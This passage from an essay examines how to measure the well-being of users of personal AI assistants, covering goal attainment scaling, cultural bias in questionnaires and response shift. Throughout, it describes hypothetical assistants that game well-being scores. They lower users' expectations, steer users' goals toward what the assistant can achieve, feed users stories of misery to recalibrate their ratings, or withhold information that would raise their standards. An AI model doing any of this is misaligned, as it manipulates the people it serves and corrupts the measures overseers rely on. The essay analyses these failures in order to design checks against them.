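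T = 50 + 10 Σwx / √((1 − ρ)Σw² + ρ(Σw)²)

Here x is the score for each goal, w is its weight and ρ is the assumed correlation between goals, usually 0.3. If everything turns out as expected, T is 50. Suppose the bus driver gives his daughter a weight of 3, his knee 2 and the accordion 1. After six months he is playing superbly (+2) and walking better than expected (+1), but his daughter hasn't replied (−1). His T is 52.2. With equal weights it would be 59.1, so the weights remove much of the increase that comes from the assistant's success at what matters less to him.

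The evidence for the method is promising but limited. Of the 18 studies in the review that compared goal scores with other relevant measures, 14 found significant correlations, but in none of them had researchers specified in advance what correlations they expected. Among 82 students, goal scores correlated at 0.71 with a simpler rating of attainment. Goal scores also respond well to change. In a study of 23 children with cerebral palsy, 18 made measurable progress on their occupational therapy goals, while only one changed on a standard scale of motor function. Gaasterland and colleagues still conclude that there is too little good research to judge the method's validity. *Setting individualised goals for people living with dementia and their family carers* (Budgett, Sommerlad and colleagues, 2023) is somewhat more positive about several goal-setting measures. It reports moderate-quality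 evidence of validity in randomised trials, but only one trial had tested reliability.

An assistant should not score its own work, because the result can depend heavily on who does the scoring. Several studies report near-perfect agreement between raters, but in *Agreement between Two Different Scoring Procedures for Goal Attainment Scaling is Low*, Bovend'Eerdt, Dawes and colleagues compared scores given by patients' own therapists with those given by an independent assessor and found an agreement of only 0.48, where 1 is perfect. The two scores for a single patient could plausibly differ by about 25 points in either direction.

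The assistant shouldn't set the expected levels alone either. If it persuades the bus driver to expect so little that his present life counts as +2 on every goal, his T score rises from 50 to 76 and nothing else changes. *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* reports that researchers have started to test whether ChatGPT can spot badly written scales, but a clearly written scale can still be too easy.

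These scores are also hard to compare between people. One person may score 60 for being able to brush his teeth again and another for finishing a novel, and the number doesn't show which achievement was harder or did more good. The meaning of 0 also varies between studies. In the dementia research, eight studies used it for a goal achieved and seven for the person's condition at the start. Developers could still compare two versions of an assistant by randomly assigning people to them and comparing the groups' average scores, as long as everyone set their goals before learning which version they would get.

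Another method lets people choose the parts of life that count. *Comparison of two instruments for measurement of quality of life* describes the SEIQoL-DW interview, in which people name their five most important areas of life, rate each from 0 to 100, and divide a pie chart to show how much each matters. *Individual quality of life in patients with multiple myeloma* cites several studies that found the interview had good validity and reliability. *A comparative analysis of health-related and individual quality of life* found that, in people with Parkinson's disease, interview scores had correlations of only about 0.35 with parts of a standard health questionnaire, which is unsurprising if people count family and autonomy as well as symptoms.

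An optimiser can also raise the score by changing how the person divides the pie chart. Suppose the bus driver rates things with his daughter at 20 and his music at 70, and gives them 40 and 15 per cent of the pie. If he later gives his daughter 10 per cent and music 45, his total rises by 15 points, although no rating has changed.

Some help fits no goal written down beforehand, but developers can ask about it later, when the person has had time to think. Three months after the bus driver posts the letter, they could ask whether he is glad the assistant pressed him to send it. They could also describe exactly how it did so, because he might welcome the result but object to the method. A "no" would be more informative than a "yes", because people often come to terms with what has happened to them, and he can't compare his life with the one in which he never wrote. His endorsement is therefore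 better used as a check than as something to maximise.

### Floors, good enough and alarms

When a person sets his own aims, general measures can protect him without becoming aims themselves. One way is to set a floor, a level below which no part of his life may fall. Tiberius advises helpers to start from values that nearly everyone shares, such as health, friendship and security, and floors could be based on these. The bus driver might agree that the assistant can fill his evenings with accordion practice as long as he rates his health at 5 out of 10 or more. If he skips his knee exercises and his rating drops to 4, the assistant puts the exercises first until the rating is back to at least 5.

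The assistant gains nothing by inflating the bus driver's score from 7 to 9, because both are above the floor. It does gain by raising a 4 to a 5, so the incentive to distort the score is strongest when he is doing badly and an honest answer matters most. Laukkonen and colleagues also criticise safety rules that set a floor but no higher aim, since a system can obey them all and still do people little good. Here, the driver's own goals give the assistant something to work for above the floor.

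The assistant can also accept the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If the bus driver wants a practice routine, it could consider plans one at a time and take the first that he is likely to rate 7 or higher. The earlier example with rare tricks shows why this is safer. If the assistant considers actions in random order and takes the first that scores above 2, the average benefit is about 1.3, and it picks a trick about once in 80 times. These figures stay the same however many actions are available, whereas picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 actions brought no benefit. The threshold has to stay low, though, because if the assistant waited for a score above 5, about five in six of the actions it accepted would be tricks.

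An alarm leads to a conversation with a human being. Suppose the bus driver rates six areas of life every month, and his sister has agreed to ring him if any rating falls below 5. If all six areas are really at 7 and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, she will get a false alarm about every eight months. If she rings only when the same area is below 5 for two months running, she will get a false alarm less than once in 25 years, provided the errors are independent, but she will hear about real trouble a month later. She may learn that he has only been working nights, which is fine, because the alarm only has to give her a reason to ask. The assistant must not get credit for months without an alarm, or it will have a reason to cheer him up on the day he fills in the form.

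### Goals that suit the assistant

An assistant that talks to someone every day can influence the goals it then fulfils. The bus driver's assistant is good at arranging tunes and planning walks but can't make his daughter answer. He gets something useful within a minute when he mentions the accordion, but only sympathy and a fourth draft of the letter when he mentions her. After two years, his list might no longer include his daughter and consist instead of arranging ten tunes, sorting his photographs and writing a family history. If he achieved all three, his score would be excellent despite the missing goal.

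Nobody has to intend this. Something similar may happen in clinics, where patients set goals with the people who will treat them and naturally choose goals that the treatment can reach. That could partly explain why goal attainment scaling responds so well to change. This influence on people's goals also weakens the idea that an assistant can learn what people want by watching them. As Cosmos Institute points out, if earlier optimisation has shaped someone's wants, a system that learns from his behaviour is partly learning from its own influence. The result may be an adaptive preference like those of the widows of Singur, except that his assistant would have helped to produce it.

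Or he may have sensibly accepted that she isn't going to reply. His list looks the same either way, so developers need other evidence. They could keep his first list, as with the engineer's desires, show it to him once a year, and record who first proposed each change. Cosmos Institute wants people to approve any change that may affect their deeper commitments. That would help, but the French bus-fare experiment suggests that reminding people they are free to refuse can make them more likely to agree.

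The best test would be for developers to ask a random half of users to revise their goals with the assistant and the other half to do so alone. They could then count how many in each group have a main goal that the assistant could complete by itself. If 45 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second did, with 200 people in each, the gap would be about three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. This would show that the assistant was shifting people's goals, but not whether the bus driver was one of those people or whether the new goals were worse.

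### Aims that do harm

People can also set harmful aims on their own. Tiberius gives the example of someone with anorexia who values being thin above everything else. Her theory gives grounds for criticising that value, because it conflicts with the person's health and with staying alive, which she needs to do to fulfil any value. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review of her later book on the theory, raises harder cases. Someone who cares only about counting blades of grass may have no other values for the counting to conflict with. A severely depressed person may value nothing at all, in which case the theory cannot easily explain why her life is going badly. An assistant that only pursued her stated goals would have nothing to do, while a floor or an alarm based on her mood would prompt someone to check on her.

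In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Sunstein (2020) recommends that regulators defer to people's informed choices unless those choices would make their lives go worse. Tiberius thinks overriding a friend's values can make sense if those values are truly harmful, the friend could change, and the helper has the right relationship with the friend and knows enough to judge all this. The right relationship depends on trust, intimacy, skill in raising difficult subjects and how far the two lives are intertwined. The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive.

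A personal AI may know more about its user than most friends do, and may be very tactful. Trust, which Tiberius defines as confidence that the helper has one's interests at heart, is harder because the company behind the assistant also has an interest in subscriptions. The assistant also doesn't have to live with the results, as a spouse would. It may therefore speak up, suggest alternatives or refuse to help with a starvation diet, but these conditions give it very little licence to change someone's aims in secret, even for the better.

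### Who writes the default

Daniel Haybron and Tiberius have defended a similar rule for governments, which they call pragmatic subjectivism and under which policies should promote whatever the people concerned see as good for them, such as pleasure for a hedonist and excellence for an Aristotelian. Kwarciński replies that policymakers can avoid choosing a concept of well-being in theory but not in practice. The same is true of assistants, because somebody at the company decides whether the app asks about goals at all, which examples it shows, where the floors start and what happens to the many users who never fill in the form. *Paternalism in economics* (2013), a chapter by Haybron and Alexandrova, similarly argues that economists dislike paternalism but often use methods that lead to very paternalistic recommendations.

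The leading developers now publish some of these choices. Laukkonen and colleagues describe OpenAI's Model Spec, first released in May 2024, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users in case they conflict. The December 2025 version adds the directives "love humanity, be curious, be warm". The document also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, issued in January 2026, is about eighty pages long and relies more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. Under it, Claude should weigh people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and may let a person rely on it if they would endorse that reliance on reflection.

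These documents are closer to letting the person set the aim than to maximising a score. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed parts of the Model Spec where their views differed from its policies, though it rejected some proposals as too risky. But Laukkonen and colleagues note that developers have yet to add specific goals for flourishing, or to decide which parts of well-being a model should support and how it should balance rival ideas of a good life. Until they do, each model's training determines the answers by default. If the bus driver never writes a list and just says one evening that he is bored, the assistant will suggest a new tune or ask about his daughter without his having chosen either.

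## Whether the instruments carry one culture's idea of a good life

An assistant that offers a bored user a new tune is treating a livelier evening as a better one. The bus driver, who wants to join a pub session, would probably agree. A piano tuner in Kyoto who likes quiet evenings and would hate to disturb his neighbours might disagree. Suppose developers score his assistant with the PANAS, an affect questionnaire whose positive items include "excited" and "enthusiastic" but not "calm". The assistant could then raise its score by livening up his evenings anyway.

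The questionnaires for life satisfaction, psychological needs and flourishing have all passed at least some tests of measurement invariance, which check whether questions work the same way across countries. These tests can't detect what a questionnaire leaves out, because they examine only the questions on the form. If a questionnaire omits calm, for example, its other questions can still work the same way in Japan and Wales. Critics therefore argue that an instrument can pass every statistical test and still carry one culture's idea of a good life, often that of a culture they call WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic).

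Even in a WEIRD country, people can object to a questionnaire that performs well statistically. *Measuring positive mental health and flourishing in Denmark* found that a short flourishing questionnaire gave reliable scores, but the Danes interviewed about it were generally critical of both its content and its form.

### Excitement and calm

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai uses the term *ideal affect* for the feelings people would like to have. In her questionnaire, people rate how much they feel excited, calm, sad and so on in a typical week, from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), and then how much they would ideally like to. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 124 datasets from more than 31,000 people. Cultures differed more in how people wanted to feel than in how they actually felt. European Americans valued excited states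 more than East Asian Americans and East Asians did.

People's ideals seem to follow the cultures they live in. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) describe an earlier study in which Hong Kong Chinese adults valued calm more and excitement less than European Americans did. Chinese Americans valued excitement more than people in Hong Kong did, and calm more than European Americans did.

Whether people prefer excitement or calm doesn't simply depend on whether their country is individualist or collectivist. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, a study of Japan and Brazil, notes that people in Latin America tend to prize excitement over calm because lively expression helps relationships there. Ideals also change over time. European Americans came to value calm more over the two decades of Tsai's data. Much of the world is barely represented in those data. The only African country in the *Supplemental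 Materials* is Ghana, with 208 people.

Developers could ask the tuner how he wants to feel and compare that with how he actually feels. People with a larger gap between the two tend to have more severe depression, so the gap probably matters. But an assistant could also close the gap by changing how he wants to feel, just as the engineer's assistant could change the engineer's ambitions.

### How happy people want to be

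An instruction to maximise life satisfaction assumes that people want as much of it as they can get. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, tested this with two survey datasets, of 7,167 and 12,819 people, from 61 countries in all. Participants rated Diener's five statements twice, once for themselves and once as they thought an "ideal or perfect person" would. In the larger dataset, 97 per cent put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15 per cent put it at the maximum.

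The ideal was higher in WEIRD countries. It correlated at 0.56 with an index of how WEIRD a country is, and at 0.51 after the researchers adjusted for people's actual satisfaction. The Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* reports that more than 80 per cent of participants in Germany and Iceland set the ideal above "very happy", while 70 per cent of those in Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan set it below. Latin Americans were about as satisfied as north-western Europeans but had lower ideals, so the ideal doesn't just reflect how satisfied people are.

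However, asking people about a perfect person may not reveal what they want for themselves. The tuner might think a perfect person is never quite satisfied with himself, yet want to be more satisfied with himself than he is.

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) directly asked 2,392 people in nine places to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem from 0 to 100. People in China, Hong Kong, India and Japan, which the researchers classed as holistic cultures because of their religious and philosophical traditions, averaged 74.4. People in Australia, Chile, Peru, Russia and the United States averaged 80.0. More than a third of participants chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose 100 for happiness, which meant never being sad.

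When the same people chose ideal levels of things like morality and safety for their society, the two groups hardly differed (71.2 and 72.6). If people in the first group simply avoided high numbers, their answers here should have been lower too. A second study of 6,239 people in 27 countries also found lower personal ideals in holistic cultures. Indonesia and the Philippines, which are collectivist but not holistic, had some of the highest personal ideals.

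The cultural difference is real but small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation in personal ideals in the first study. An assistant that knows the tuner is Japanese can therefore infer very little about how happy he wants to be. The more general result is that most people everywhere want less than the maximum.

### Happiness that includes other people

The psychologists Hidefumi Hitokoto and Yukiko Uchida developed a questionnaire in Japan for *interdependent happiness*, which depends on the happiness of the people around you. It covers, for example, whether people make those close to them happy, whether they can do as they like without troubling others, and whether their lives are stable, even if ordinary. Suppose the tuner wins a concert hall contract that an old friend also wanted. He might become more satisfied with his own life, but his score on this questionnaire could fall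 if he felt that winning had hurt the friendship.

Some people also think that happiness is risky. Krys and colleagues describe four such beliefs that Mohsen Joshanloo and Dan Weijers identified: that happiness makes bad things more likely, that pursuing it makes you a worse person, that being happy is bad for you and for others, and that pursuing it harms others. *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being* notes that some people in collectivist cultures may also see strong, excited feelings as a threat to harmony.

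If the tuner believes that good fortune invites bad, he may answer 6 to avoid tempting fate. His assistant could raise the answer by talking him out of the belief. That might be kind if the belief spoils every good thing that happens to him, but the higher score wouldn't show whether it was.

The effects of wanting to be happy may also differ between cultures. *Do people who highly value happiness tend to ruminate?* describes research by Brett Ford and colleagues in which American students who valued happiness highly had lower well-being, while students in Japan and Taiwan who did so had higher. Ford's team suggests that the East Asian students pursued happiness by spending time with others and helping them. These are correlations among students, but they are a reason not to assume that advice that works in the United States will work in Japan.

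People outside Asia also value harmony. *Lay Definitions of Happiness across Nations* reports that people in several countries most often defined happiness in terms of inner harmony and close relationships. Gallup and a Japanese foundation, Wellbeing for Planet Earth, have added questions about balance, peace and calm to Gallup's world survey. The World Happiness Report for 2022 found that most people in nearly every country preferred a calm life to an exciting one, and that this preference was no stronger in the East than elsewhere. A questionnaire that leaves out calm may therefore also serve many people in the West badly.

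### What people hear in a question

In cognitive interviewing, researchers ask people to explain a survey question in their own words to find out how they understand it. *The development of the Global Flourishing Study questionnaire* reports that Gallup interviewed ten people this way in each of 22 countries (twenty in India). The researchers revised 30 of the final survey's 109 questions during development, many because of these interviews and a larger pretest.

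The word "community" confused people in many countries, so the researchers replaced a question about belonging to one's local community with one about belonging in one's country, which is easier to understand but measures something different. When asked about their freedom to pursue what matters, some people thought of money or family duties, and others of restrictions on women. In Japan, the translation of "religious services" suggested a rare and solemn occasion such as a funeral, but the researchers kept it so that the survey would be consistent across countries.

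VanderWeele's 12 items went into the annual survey unchanged because they were the foundation of the study. A developer would also be most likely to use these items as a target. In the interviews, most people understood the item about giving up happiness now for more later as a question about sacrifice. But the few Egyptians who explained it gave such different answers that the analysts could find no shared interpretation.

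The questionnaire's developers accept that their framework comes from the West and that most of the scholars they consulted were from or worked in Western countries. They added questions on balance and inner peace to the survey, but not to the 12-item index, so an assistant that maximised the index score would get no credit for its user's peace of mind.

People also use the same numbers differently, even when they understand the question in the same way. Psychologists call these habits response styles. Some people agree with almost anything, some choose the ends of a scale, and some stay near the middle, as researchers have often found in Japan. Suppose the tuner reports only half of his distance from the midpoint:

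answer = 5 + ½ × (satisfaction − 5)

If his satisfaction falls to 2, he answers 3.5, so an alarm set for answers below 3 doesn't go off. If his satisfaction then rises by 2 points, his answer rises by only 1.

One correction is to express each answer relative to the same person's average across a wide range of questions. Tsai and colleagues did this with their ratings of feelings, so that someone who gave everything a 4 would not appear to crave excitement. This can't be done with a single rating of life satisfaction. Krys and colleagues instead compared regions. North-western Europeans had the highest ideals even though they tend to avoid extreme answers, so response styles probably didn't produce the overall pattern, though they may still affect the figures for Japan.

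### Whether a personal AI needs comparable scores

Universalists reply that people's lives go well for similar reasons almost everywhere. Church and colleagues found that need satisfaction predicted well-being to a similar degree in all eight countries they studied. *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) reports that people who regularly attend religious services have higher flourishing scores across the study's countries. Married people score higher than single people in many of them, but lower in India and Tanzania. More educated people usually score higher too, but not in Hong Kong.

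Universalists can add that a personal AI only has to compare the tuner with his own past. If he reads a question in the same odd way each time and always answers near the middle of the scale, his scores still show the direction of change. The Global Flourishing Study similarly treats its data mainly as 22 closely related studies, with researchers analysing each country separately before combining the results.

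This reply is convincing for questions that cover what matters to him, but it doesn't address what a questionnaire leaves out. If evening walks make him calmer but no more enthusiastic, his positive score on the PANAS doesn't change. Similar correlates don't solve this problem either, because they show only what is associated with the things a questionnaire includes.

An assistant also needs a default aim for people who haven't told it what they want. Among the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study, Sweden ranks second for life evaluation but 19th for meaning. An assistant that aims at life evaluation would leave most Swedes alone, while one that aims at meaning might ask them about their purpose in life. We can't tell from the Swedes' answers which aim is the right default.

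Training on pooled data reintroduces comparisons between people. Suppose lively outings raise satisfaction by 1 point for half of all users and lower it by 1 point for the other half, so the average effect is zero. If the people who dislike outings report only half of any change, their answers fall by 0.5 while the others' rise by 1. The average reported change is then +0.25, and a model trained on these answers learns to recommend outings. The calculation uses only changes within each person, but the result still depends on how different people use the scale.

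The same problem arises when a company has to decide which users to help first. If it has only enough counsellors to ring the thousand users with the lowest scores, people who avoid giving themselves low scores will wait longer for a call. If it focuses on users whose scores rise fastest, people who avoid both ends of the scale will seem less worth helping.

### The model that reads the answers

Language models are increasingly used in scoring a person's flourishing. A model may translate the question, infer a mood from messages or assess whether an answer is cause for concern, and it was trained to do so on text that over-represents some cultures.

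*Which Humans?* (Atari et al., 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less ChatGPT answered like people there (a correlation of −0.70). *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao et al., 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and found that their values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the later models to answer as someone from a given country brought their answers closer to those of people there in 71 to 81 per cent of cases.

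Those models are now old, and today's assistants may lean less, or differently. Neither study asked a model to judge how well somebody's life was going. Developers could test that with pairs of diary entries, one exuberant and one restrained, about days their writers rated equally good. If the model rates "a quiet day, nothing to complain about" lower than "best day ever!", an assistant optimising the model's ratings would be rewarded for getting the tuner to write more exuberantly. The Flourishing AI Benchmark and ImpactBench also use language models as judges, so any lean could affect their scores.

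Telling the model that he is Japanese might correct the average error but introduce a new one. Many people in Kyoto like noisy evenings, and an assistant that assumed otherwise would be replacing an American default with a stereotype. It would do better to ask him what his own good days are like and follow his description.

### Testing local measures against imported ones

The dispute continues partly because most of the evidence concerns what people say they value. Even if someone values harmony highly, a harmony score may add nothing to what a life satisfaction score already shows about their life. A better test would be whether adding a locally built measure to the imported one improves predictions of how people's lives go later.

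Early evidence hints that the kind of happiness an instrument measures might matter. The Association for Psychological Science describes research in which Japanese people with more interdependent happiness showed less activity in genes that promote inflammation, while happiness based on personal pleasure appeared to bring no such benefit. The article says that interdependent happiness prevents this activity, which is a strong causal claim, and gene activity reflects only a small part of how well someone's life is going. Still, comparing how different kinds of happiness relate to health is the right approach.

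A fuller study could start in, say, Japan, Ghana, Mexico and Denmark. In each country, local researchers would interview people about what makes a life go well and build a questionnaire from the answers rather than from Diener's or VanderWeele's list. Participants would then complete all four local questionnaires and the imported ones, and the researchers would follow them for three years. With about 800 people per country, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting a questionnaire that explained an extra 1 per cent of the variation in an outcome.

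Using every questionnaire in every country would show whether a local questionnaire predicts well because it is better overall or because it suits that country. If the Japanese questionnaire predicted best everywhere, it would be a better questionnaire, and Danes should use it too. If each questionnaire predicted best in its own country, developers would have good reason to use different measures in different places. If the local questionnaires added nothing anywhere, the universalists would have a much stronger case.

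The researchers would have to choose the outcomes in advance, and these can reflect a culture's ideas too. Illness and early death are bad almost everywhere. Other outcomes, such as whether a close friend thinks the person's life has gone well, should come from the local interviews. If the researchers looked only at income and promotions, they would miss the tuner's old friendship with his rival, whichever questionnaire he had filled in.

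## Whether the life has changed or only the answer

The piano tuner chooses answers near the middle of every scale. Developers can still compare his answers in January and June if he keeps doing this, but not if his way of answering changes in between. A response shift is a change in a person's answer caused by a change in their standards or their use of the scale, rather than in their life. It can affect any self-report measure, and an assistant that talks to someone every evening can cause it.

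*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than they had before it, although interviews suggested that it had helped. Howard's team suspected that the participants were now judging themselves by a stricter standard.

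### Three forms of response shift

In *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, Sprangers and Schwartz (1999) brought the idea to the study of patients and distinguished three forms of it, which Vanier and colleagues illustrate.

*Recalibration* changes what the numbers mean. Someone who rates their chronic back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after experiencing the worse pain of a kidney stone. *Reprioritisation* changes how much each part of life counts. After a car crash that permanently limits their movement, people may care more about friendships and less about physical fitness. *Reconceptualisation* changes what a word covers. Someone who thought of exhaustion as physical may start to count it as part of mental health after going through depression.

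Prati and Senik (2026) point out in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that the paralysed accident victims in Brickman's 1978 study, the most famous study of patients, rated themselves significantly less happy than the comparison group did. Despite this result, people often cite the study as proof that accident victims soon recover their old happiness. The victims also rated their lives before the accident higher than the comparison group rated theirs. The accident may have changed what they counted as a good life, or they may have been nostalgic.

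*Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods, found that patients recalibrated partly by comparing themselves with people in poorer health.

Response shifts are common but usually modest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies. Of these, 130 found at least one shift, but only 16 per cent of the 4,868 effects tested showed one. Recalibration typically moved scores by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Given the spread of answers in the Japanese survey, that is 0.5 to 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. These shifts mostly accompanied illness or treatment, and an assistant trying to cause them might have a larger effect.

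### A life worth 60

Suppose a potter with arthritis has a life worth 60 on a hidden scale, where 0 is the worst life she thinks possible and 100 the best. In September she rates her life at 6 out of 10. By March her life is exactly the same, but she has come to think that 80 is the best possible. She now answers 7.5, because

answer = 10 × (life − worst) / (best − worst)

and 60 is three quarters of 80. Prati and Senik use an equivalent formula to study how whole countries' answers change.

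Lowering the bottom of the scale also raises her answer. If she still thought 100 was the best possible but had come to imagine lives as bad as −50, she would answer 7.3. Her assistant could raise her score by steadily supplying stories about misery. Lowering the top also helps the assistant later, because each real improvement then raises her answer more. With the top at 80, a real gain of 8 points adds 1 point to her answer instead of 0.8.

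The scale can also stretch. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a forum post, describes someone who rates himself 8 out of 10 until he learns from an experience that life can be much better than he had thought. He now feels like an 8 out of 50, or about 2 on the original form, although his life is no worse. Similarly, if a master potter showed our potter what glazes can do and her idea of the best possible life rose to 120, she would answer 5. An assistant that optimised her score would have a reason not to tell her about the workshop.

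The hidden 60 is an assumption. Someone who thinks flourishing is life satisfaction may ask what that number could be, apart from the potter's own judgement. Prati and Senik distinguish two explanations: in the *hedonic treadmill*, standards affect how satisfied people are, while in *rescaling* they affect only how people report it. If the potter really minds her stiff hands less, she is more satisfied, and a defender of life satisfaction should count that as a gain. If she minds them as much as before but now gives a higher number for the same level of satisfaction, her score is distorted under any theory of flourishing. Both explanations predict the same answers, and Prati and Senik think no study has conclusively separated them. The distinction makes little difference to a capability theorist, because the potter's options are the same either way.

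### How people use the numbers

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured how people use rating scales by asking calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. For example, about 3,350 online workers rated the darkness of a circle from 0 to 100. The researchers used 18 such questions to estimate how high each person's answers tended to run (the "shifter") and how widely they spread (the "stretcher").

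To check the method, they had people rate their own height from 0 to 100 and also give it in feet and inches. A perfect match between the two would give a coefficient of 1. Correcting for scale use and random error raised the coefficient from 0.49 to 0.85 for height and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. But when people answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, only 55 per cent of the variation in the shifter persisted, compared with 89 per cent for the stretcher. Comparing someone with her own past therefore removes only part of the problem, even without an assistant involved.

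Over decades the changes may be much larger. Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959. In 1964 a new sample rated their lives as of five years earlier, and the average was only 5.92. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 points of such gaps to memory, because people underestimated their own earlier ratings by that much after just two weeks, and the rest to rescaling. With this correction, Americans' satisfaction at least roughly doubled between 1959 and 2008, while their uncorrected answers showed no clear trend. That is a lot to conclude from remembered ratings, since any error accumulates from one period to the next. However, corrected satisfaction still rises if the memory error is five times as large. The correction can also reveal harm. Ukrainians' average rating was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected figure fell after the Russian invasion.

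Other evidence is mixed. In *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, Harrison (2025) found that the effect of events such as unemployment and bereavement on Germans' life satisfaction fell by about 35 per cent between 1991 and 2022, as one would expect if the scale had stretched. But in a forum post, *Some evidence that people aren't getting happier over time*, Harrison reported that the link between low satisfaction and decisions such as leaving a job did not weaken, and took this as evidence against rescaling. Commenters pointed out that a stretched scale could make the link weaker or stronger.

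Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that, even if nobody's standards change, we often can't tell which of two groups is happier on average without assuming how far apart the steps on the scale are. Suppose everyone who uses assistant A answers 6, while half of assistant B's users answer 4 and half answer 9. B has the higher average, 6.5. But if answers of 4, 6 and 9 stand for happiness levels of 30, 60 and 80, then A's users average 60 and B's only 55. Bond and Lang could reverse standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research by changing the spacing in ways they consider plausible.

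In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) found experimentally that most people space the steps on a scale nearly evenly. They then recalculated the results of 73 papers on well-being. About a quarter of the estimates changed sign under some plausible spacing, and about 60 per cent did if any spacing that kept the answers in order was allowed. Uneven spacing is therefore a serious objection, but it doesn't make the data useless.

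The relative sizes of effects were much less robust than their signs. Mild departures from even spacing greatly changed how much income it would take to make up for unemployment. A personal AI has to compare the sizes of effects whenever it decides whether to spend the evening on someone's job search or on her friendships. Developers could compare medians, which don't depend on the spacing, but an assistant could make a tenth of its users miserable without changing the median.

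Kaiser and Oswald offer a different reply, based on behaviour. They found that low ratings predict exits, and that each point lower on the scale goes with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving, even when they compare the same person in different years. This pattern would be surprising if people chose their numbers arbitrarily. But it doesn't settle whether the potter's standards are sound, because, as in the engineer's case, lower standards can change what she does as well as what she answers.

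### When the standard is the treatment

Changing someone's standards can itself help them. A therapist may teach a perfectionist to stop treating every flawed pot as a failure. The Stoic philosopher Seneca advised setting aside a few days to live on the cheapest food, to learn that poverty is less frightening than it seems. Harrison notes that practising gratitude for not being ill is also deliberate rescaling.

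Good treatment can even make a score worse. *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology* explains that learning about a disorder can change how psychiatric patients answer questions about their symptoms. A patient who learns that bodily symptoms can be part of depression may then report more depression.

So a rule against changing standards would prevent a lot of good help. Suppose the potter's 7.5 came about in one of two ways. In a group at a pain clinic, she spent some angry weeks mourning the hands she had at 30, and then stopped comparing herself with her younger self. Or her assistant, instructed to raise her score, told her most evenings about potters forced to sell their wheels. We need some way to tell the wiser standard from the one the assistant induced.

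*Disclosure* helps, but it is neither enough nor always necessary. The clinic told her what the group was for, while the assistant didn't explain its purpose. But an assistant could announce that it was about to offer comforting comparisons and still choose them just as selectively. And a novel or a friend's illness can make someone wiser without any disclosure.

*Endorsement on reflection* is a test of whether she approves of the change once she understands how it happened. But she judges the new standard partly by that same standard. Developers could also ask her in September whether she would want to come to think this way. If she approves both before and after, that is good evidence. If she refuses beforehand and is grateful later, it is hard to say which answer should count, because people who have not yet lived with an illness often reject the idea of accepting it.

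We can test *durability* by switching the assistant off for two months. If her rating falls back to 6, the new standard probably depended on the evening stories. If it stays at 7.5, we learn less, since the widows of Singur kept their low expectations without anyone reminding them. A fall isn't conclusive either, because people who give up meditation may lose its benefits too.

*Agreement with informants* relies on someone whose standards the assistant hasn't changed. Her husband might say that she laughs more and has gone back to teaching, or that she no longer goes into the studio. But he may be pleased only because she complains less.

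Two further checks seem more useful, because neither relies on the potter's new standards. One is whether those standards rest on true beliefs. If her doctor could prescribe a drug that would raise her life to 85, then 80 isn't the best possible, however sincerely she believes it is. The other is whether the assistant would have said the same things without the score as its target. Developers could run a copy with no target and count how often each version mentioned people who were worse off. If the version with the target did so three times as often, the score would be the likely reason. Neither check can show whether it is wise to dwell on a true but discouraging view of her prospects, and people will reasonably disagree about that.

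### Checking the answer in March

Several methods could show whether the potter's life has improved from 60 to 75 or her idea of the best possible life has fallen to 80. The table gives the answers we would expect in March if her memory were perfect and she judged everyone by the same standards.

| What she rates in March | If her life improved | If only the top of her scale fell |
|---|---|---|
| Her life now | 7.5 | 7.5 |
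| Her life last September | 6 | 7.5 |
| A fictional person whose life is worth 50 | 5 | 6.25 |
| What she called the best possible life in September | 10 | 12.5 |

#### Retrospective re-rating

Asking her to rate last September again, which researchers call the then-test, puts both ratings on the same scale. It suits ratings of life satisfaction, health or relationships better than ratings of momentary feelings, because few people remember how they felt at a particular moment. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* includes an invented dialogue in which a patient rates his pain at 8 before treatment and 5 afterwards, then decides that the 8 should have been a 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one.

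The test's weak point is its reliance on memory. Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect to have improved may remember their starting point as worse than it was. An assistant could exploit this by telling the potter she has improved a lot. If she then rated September at 5, her imaginary gain would be 2.5 points, larger than the one the test was meant to expose. In a study that Prati and Senik cite, memory errors over two weeks averaged about 0.13 points in Western countries but more than 0.4 in South Africa.

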